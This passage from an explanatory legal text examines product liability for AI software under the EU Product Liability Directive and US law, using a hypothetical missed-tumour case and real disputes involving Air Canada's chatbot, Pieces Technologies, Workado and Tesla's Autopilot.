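The declared error rate helps the supplier at first, because a single missed tumour is consistent with a sensitivity of 90%. But publishing a poor figure doesn't make unsafe software safe. If 90% is good for this kind of software, though, Anna needs more evidence, such as a much lower sensitivity on the new scanner. The declared figure then helps her, because it shows how much protection the supplier led people to expect.

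Once Anna has proved a defect, the court presumes that it caused her damage if defects of that kind typically cause such damage. The supplier can try to rebut this by arguing that the software would have missed her tumour on the old scanner too. Suppose the software catches 90 of 100 tumours on the old scanner and 60 of the same 100 on the new one. Of the 40 it misses on the new scanner, it would have caught at least 30 on the old one. If Anna's tumour is typical of those 40, the chance that the drop in performance caused the miss is therefore at least 75%.

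If the software still catches 85 of the 100, it misses 15, and it might have missed ten of those anyway. The supplier can then argue that there is only a one in three chance that the software would otherwise have caught her case. The supplier can also argue that an earlier diagnosis would not have changed her treatment, which is a question for doctors.

A known fragility mainly weakens the supplier's defence. Suppose the supplier's tests had shown that the software did badly on grainy images, and it had approved only two other makes of scanner in its instructions. The court has to consider those instructions, but under the recitals a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Foreseeable use also includes some misuse, and a supplier can foresee that hospitals will replace their scanners. The supplier would have a stronger defence if the software had detected the unapproved scanner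 and not scored its images.

The test results would also defeat the *state-of-the-art defence*, which requires the supplier to prove that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Under the recitals, the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a supplier that never ran the tests is no better off than one that ran them and ignored the results. The defence isn't available everywhere, because member states may keep existing national rules that exclude it, or may exclude it for specific categories of product in the public interest.

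**A missing fallback** can be a design defect. Anna could argue that the software should have recognised that her image was unlike those it was built for and passed it to a radiologist as unread. Similarly, according to the recitals, a product that relies on the internet could be defective if it becomes unsafe when the connection fails. If the software showed images as "clear" whenever it lost its connection, she might argue that this was an obvious malfunction. If the court agreed, it would presume a defect.

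The court also presumes a defect if Anna shows that the software broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. Article 15 of the AI Act is of limited use here because it makes fail-safe plans optional. It does require an "appropriate" level of robustness, but a breach is hard to prove without a standard that defines that level.

**An unrepeatable output** can help either side. Suppose engineers reload Anna's image and the software now flags it. The supplier may argue that the software works and the fault lay elsewhere, perhaps in the image transfer from the scanner. But if the software flags the image in only seven of ten further runs, Anna can argue that a safe product would not leave the detection of a visible tumour to chance.

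If the cause remains unclear, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided that Anna faces excessive difficulty in proving them, in particular because of technical complexity, and shows that what she is trying to prove is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the model works, and the recitals name machine learning as a factor in deciding whether a case is too complex. The supplier can contest the presumption, for example with a reliable record of the original run.

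The radiologist's mistake doesn't reduce what the supplier owes Anna, although the supplier may be able to recover part of it from the hospital under national law. Her own fault could reduce it, for example if she had ignored a letter asking her to return for another scan. If the supplier rents a defective model from another company, she can claim from both. She has three years to sue, starting when she knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. Her right to sue normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

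### Records as evidence

An injured person usually knows much less about a product than its manufacturer does. Once Anna has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the Directive requires the supplier to disclose the relevant evidence it has. She might produce her original image and a radiologist's opinion that the tumour was visible, then ask for the test results for each scanner, the log of the original run and a list of later updates.

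The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets, for instance by restricting who sees the documents. It can also require the supplier to present technical evidence in an understandable form. If the supplier fails to disclose required evidence, the court presumes that the software was defective.

The supplier may have deleted the log after the AI Act's six-month minimum, before Anna's doctors found the tumour. The duty to disclose covers only evidence at the supplier's disposal, so deleting the log on schedule might not trigger the presumption of a defect. Anna could argue that six months was too short for software whose mistakes are often discovered late, since the AI Act requires a period suited to the system's purpose. Her argument would be simpler if the software had no means of logging, because under the recitals a lack of legally required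 logging is grounds for presuming a defect.

Thorough records carry a risk for the supplier because they may show that it knew about a weakness. Under the Directive, a cautious lawyer would still be wrong to advise against looking for weaknesses, because the state-of-the-art defence does not depend on what the supplier actually knew, and the supplier would lose the evidence it needs to rebut a presumption. The advice makes more sense in the United States, where proof that a company knew of a danger can support *punitive damages*, which courts add to compensation to punish the company.

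### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Anna could also sue the hospital for failing to test the software on its new scanner. The hospital isn't the manufacturer, so this would be a fault-based claim under national law, and the Directive's rules that help claimants with evidence wouldn't apply.

The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, to make fault-based claims easier. It would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and presume a causal link under certain conditions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports that the Commission signalled the withdrawal in February 2025, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. The formal notice of withdrawal appeared in the Official Journal on 6 October 2025, according to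 EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

The withdrawal matters most to people whose losses the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover. Someone turned down for a job because of a biased hiring tool has to rely on other laws, such as national discrimination law, and on whatever access to evidence those laws provide.

### Three disputes about accuracy

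After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It answered that passengers could apply for them within 90 days of the ticket date. The answer linked to a page where the airline said it gave no such reductions after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, and Air Canada later refused a refund.

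In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims tribunal in Canada, held the airline liable for misleading information from its chatbot. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it had carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

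Moffatt's claim was for negligence, so the decision doesn't make companies liable for every wrong answer from a chatbot. Air Canada didn't explain what kind of chatbot it used or how it kept the answers accurate. A company with evidence of regular testing might have a better chance, but it would still have to explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. Air Canada also never showed what the reduced fare would have been, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure when it set the amount owed. Other courts don't have to follow this small-claims decision.

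In the United States, authorities can take action over an accuracy claim even if no one has been hurt. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that summarised patients' notes, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. Texas considered the figure "likely inaccurate", according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, and alleged a possible breach of its deceptive trade practices law. The Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* announced a settlement in September 2024.

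Under its settlement with the Texas Attorney General, Pieces had to explain clearly what its metrics meant or have an auditor substantiate them. Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) noted that the company paid no penalty, although state law allows up to $10,000 per violation. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it had done nothing wrong and that its figure was accurate, and no court ruled on the dispute.

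The advertised rate would have been hard to prove even if true. By the rule of three, supporting it with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 independent summaries without a severe hallucination. At five minutes per summary, checking them would take a clinician 25,000 hours.

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-generated writing and claimed that it was over 98% accurate. *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), a notice from the US Federal Trade Commission, alleges that developers had trained or fine-tuned the underlying model to classify only academic texts, whereas Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing material. On non-academic AI-generated text, the model was right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This figure doesn't measure how often the model mistook human writing for AI-generated writing, which could matter more to a writer whose client accuses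 them of cheating.

The FTC described the problem as a misleading accuracy claim, but an engineer would also call it a lack of robustness to a distribution shift. A high score on academic texts would not have justified the advertisement. The FTC approved the final order by three votes to none. Workado may make claims about how well such tools work only if they are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence at the time, and it must keep that evidence. A company under such an order can't publish a figure before testing it, even if the figure turns out to be right.

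### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Tesla's driver-assistance software, Autopilot. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV with two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

Tesla blamed the driver, but on 26 June 2025 the federal district court in Miami issued its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), which allowed the main claims to go to a jury. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that the court thought jurors could reasonably find a design defect because drivers could switch Autopilot on in places where it was not designed to work, including the road in Key Largo.

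Under this theory, the alleged defect is that Autopilot operated in conditions outside its specification when it could have been designed not to switch on there. The theory doesn't require Autopilot to have performed badly on the roads it was meant for. The same argument would apply to X-ray software that scores images from an unapproved scanner.

In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. This left the company owing $19.5 million to Benavides' estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

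Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of those three states have asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would be about $128 million on the reported figures. Curley's *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026) reports the victims' side's reply that jurors heard enough evidence that Tesla had misled the driver about Autopilot's safety. The appeal was still pending in November 2026, when Tesla again argued that McGee's recklessness, rather than a defect, had caused the crash, according to Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026).

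The EU Directive would treat such a crash differently. Its recitals count users' lack of concentration as misuse that a manufacturer may have to foresee, so the driver's distraction alone would not defeat the claim. If the court found that a defect helped cause the crash, the manufacturer would owe the victims full compensation, because another person's mistake doesn't reduce its liability to them. But the Directive doesn't provide for punitive damages, which make up most of the award against Tesla.

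### Whether following a standard protects a developer

Developers can make a reasonable case for this protection. A standard draws on many specialists' experience, and developers can consult it before releasing a product, whereas a court sees the product only after an accident. If courts can always demand one more safeguard, developers can't know when they have done enough. They may also add features whose risks nobody has studied. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), the business lobby's page on its brief supporting Tesla, makes a related objection to any "duty to adopt non-standard automotive features".

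However, standards take years to write, the companies that sell the products help write the standards, and a general standard may leave out the danger that matters in a particular hospital. A standard might require the X-ray supplier to test its software with artificial noise. Passing that test would be a poor excuse if the supplier already knew that the software failed on a real scanner.

EU law presumes that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule, but complying with the rule creates no presumption that the product is safe. Compliance still helps the supplier, because it removes one of Anna's routes to a presumption of defect and gives the court evidence of what the public could expect. But the supplier has a complete defence only if it proves that the legal requirements themselves caused the defect. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so following one will rarely meet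 that condition. Following one does create a presumption of conformity with duties under the AI Act, but that presumption does not apply to Anna's claim for compensation.

The United States has no single rule, because product liability is mostly state law. Courts generally treat compliance with industry practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive proof. In a claim about defective design, many states ask whether a safer design was feasible at a reasonable cost, and a design can be feasible even if no competitor used it. Some states presume that a product was not defective if it met government safety rules, though the claimant can rebut this. How much compliance protects a developer therefore depends on the state, and mandatory rules usually carry more weight than voluntary standards.

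### Whether unpredictability is an excuse

A developer might argue that liability for errors nobody could have foreseen would not make its products safer, because no further test would have revealed them. Such liability might also keep useful products off the market. If X-ray software helps radiologists find 50 extra tumours a year and misses five they would have caught without it, patients as a group are better off, but the supplier could face five lawsuits.

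The argument against this excuse is that the developer chose to release a system whose behaviour it could not fully predict. The developer can test the system, restrict where people use it, add a fallback, insure itself and spread the cost over all its customers, none of which Anna could do. A rule that excused developers of unpredictable systems would also give them a reason to prefer such systems.

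Both arguments require distinguishing a single output from a rate of failure. The supplier can't know which patient's tumour its software will miss, but it can measure how many tumours the software misses on each kind of scanner. It can also measure how much the results vary between identical runs. An individual error can therefore be unpredictable even though the weakness behind it is easy to discover.

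The EU Directive largely rejects the excuse. Its recitals say that a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm. The supplier might still succeed with the state-of-the-art defence, but it would have to prove that nobody could have discovered the weakness at any point while the software was under its control. If the software is regularly updated, that period may last for years after the sale. The defence will be difficult to use for failures on unfamiliar images or reworded questions, which researchers have studied for years, but it is more plausible for a new kind of attack.

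US law gives somewhat more weight to unpredictability as a defense. Negligence depends on what a reasonable company could have foreseen, and many states also consider foreseeable risks when they judge a product's design. However, the company usually needs to have foreseen only the general kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. A carmaker can predict that some drivers will stop watching the road, even if it can't predict when or where. Unpredictability is even less help against a claim based on a specific promise, such as an advertised error rate of one in 100,000, because a supplier that can't predict how its software will perform has no sound basis for making that promise.
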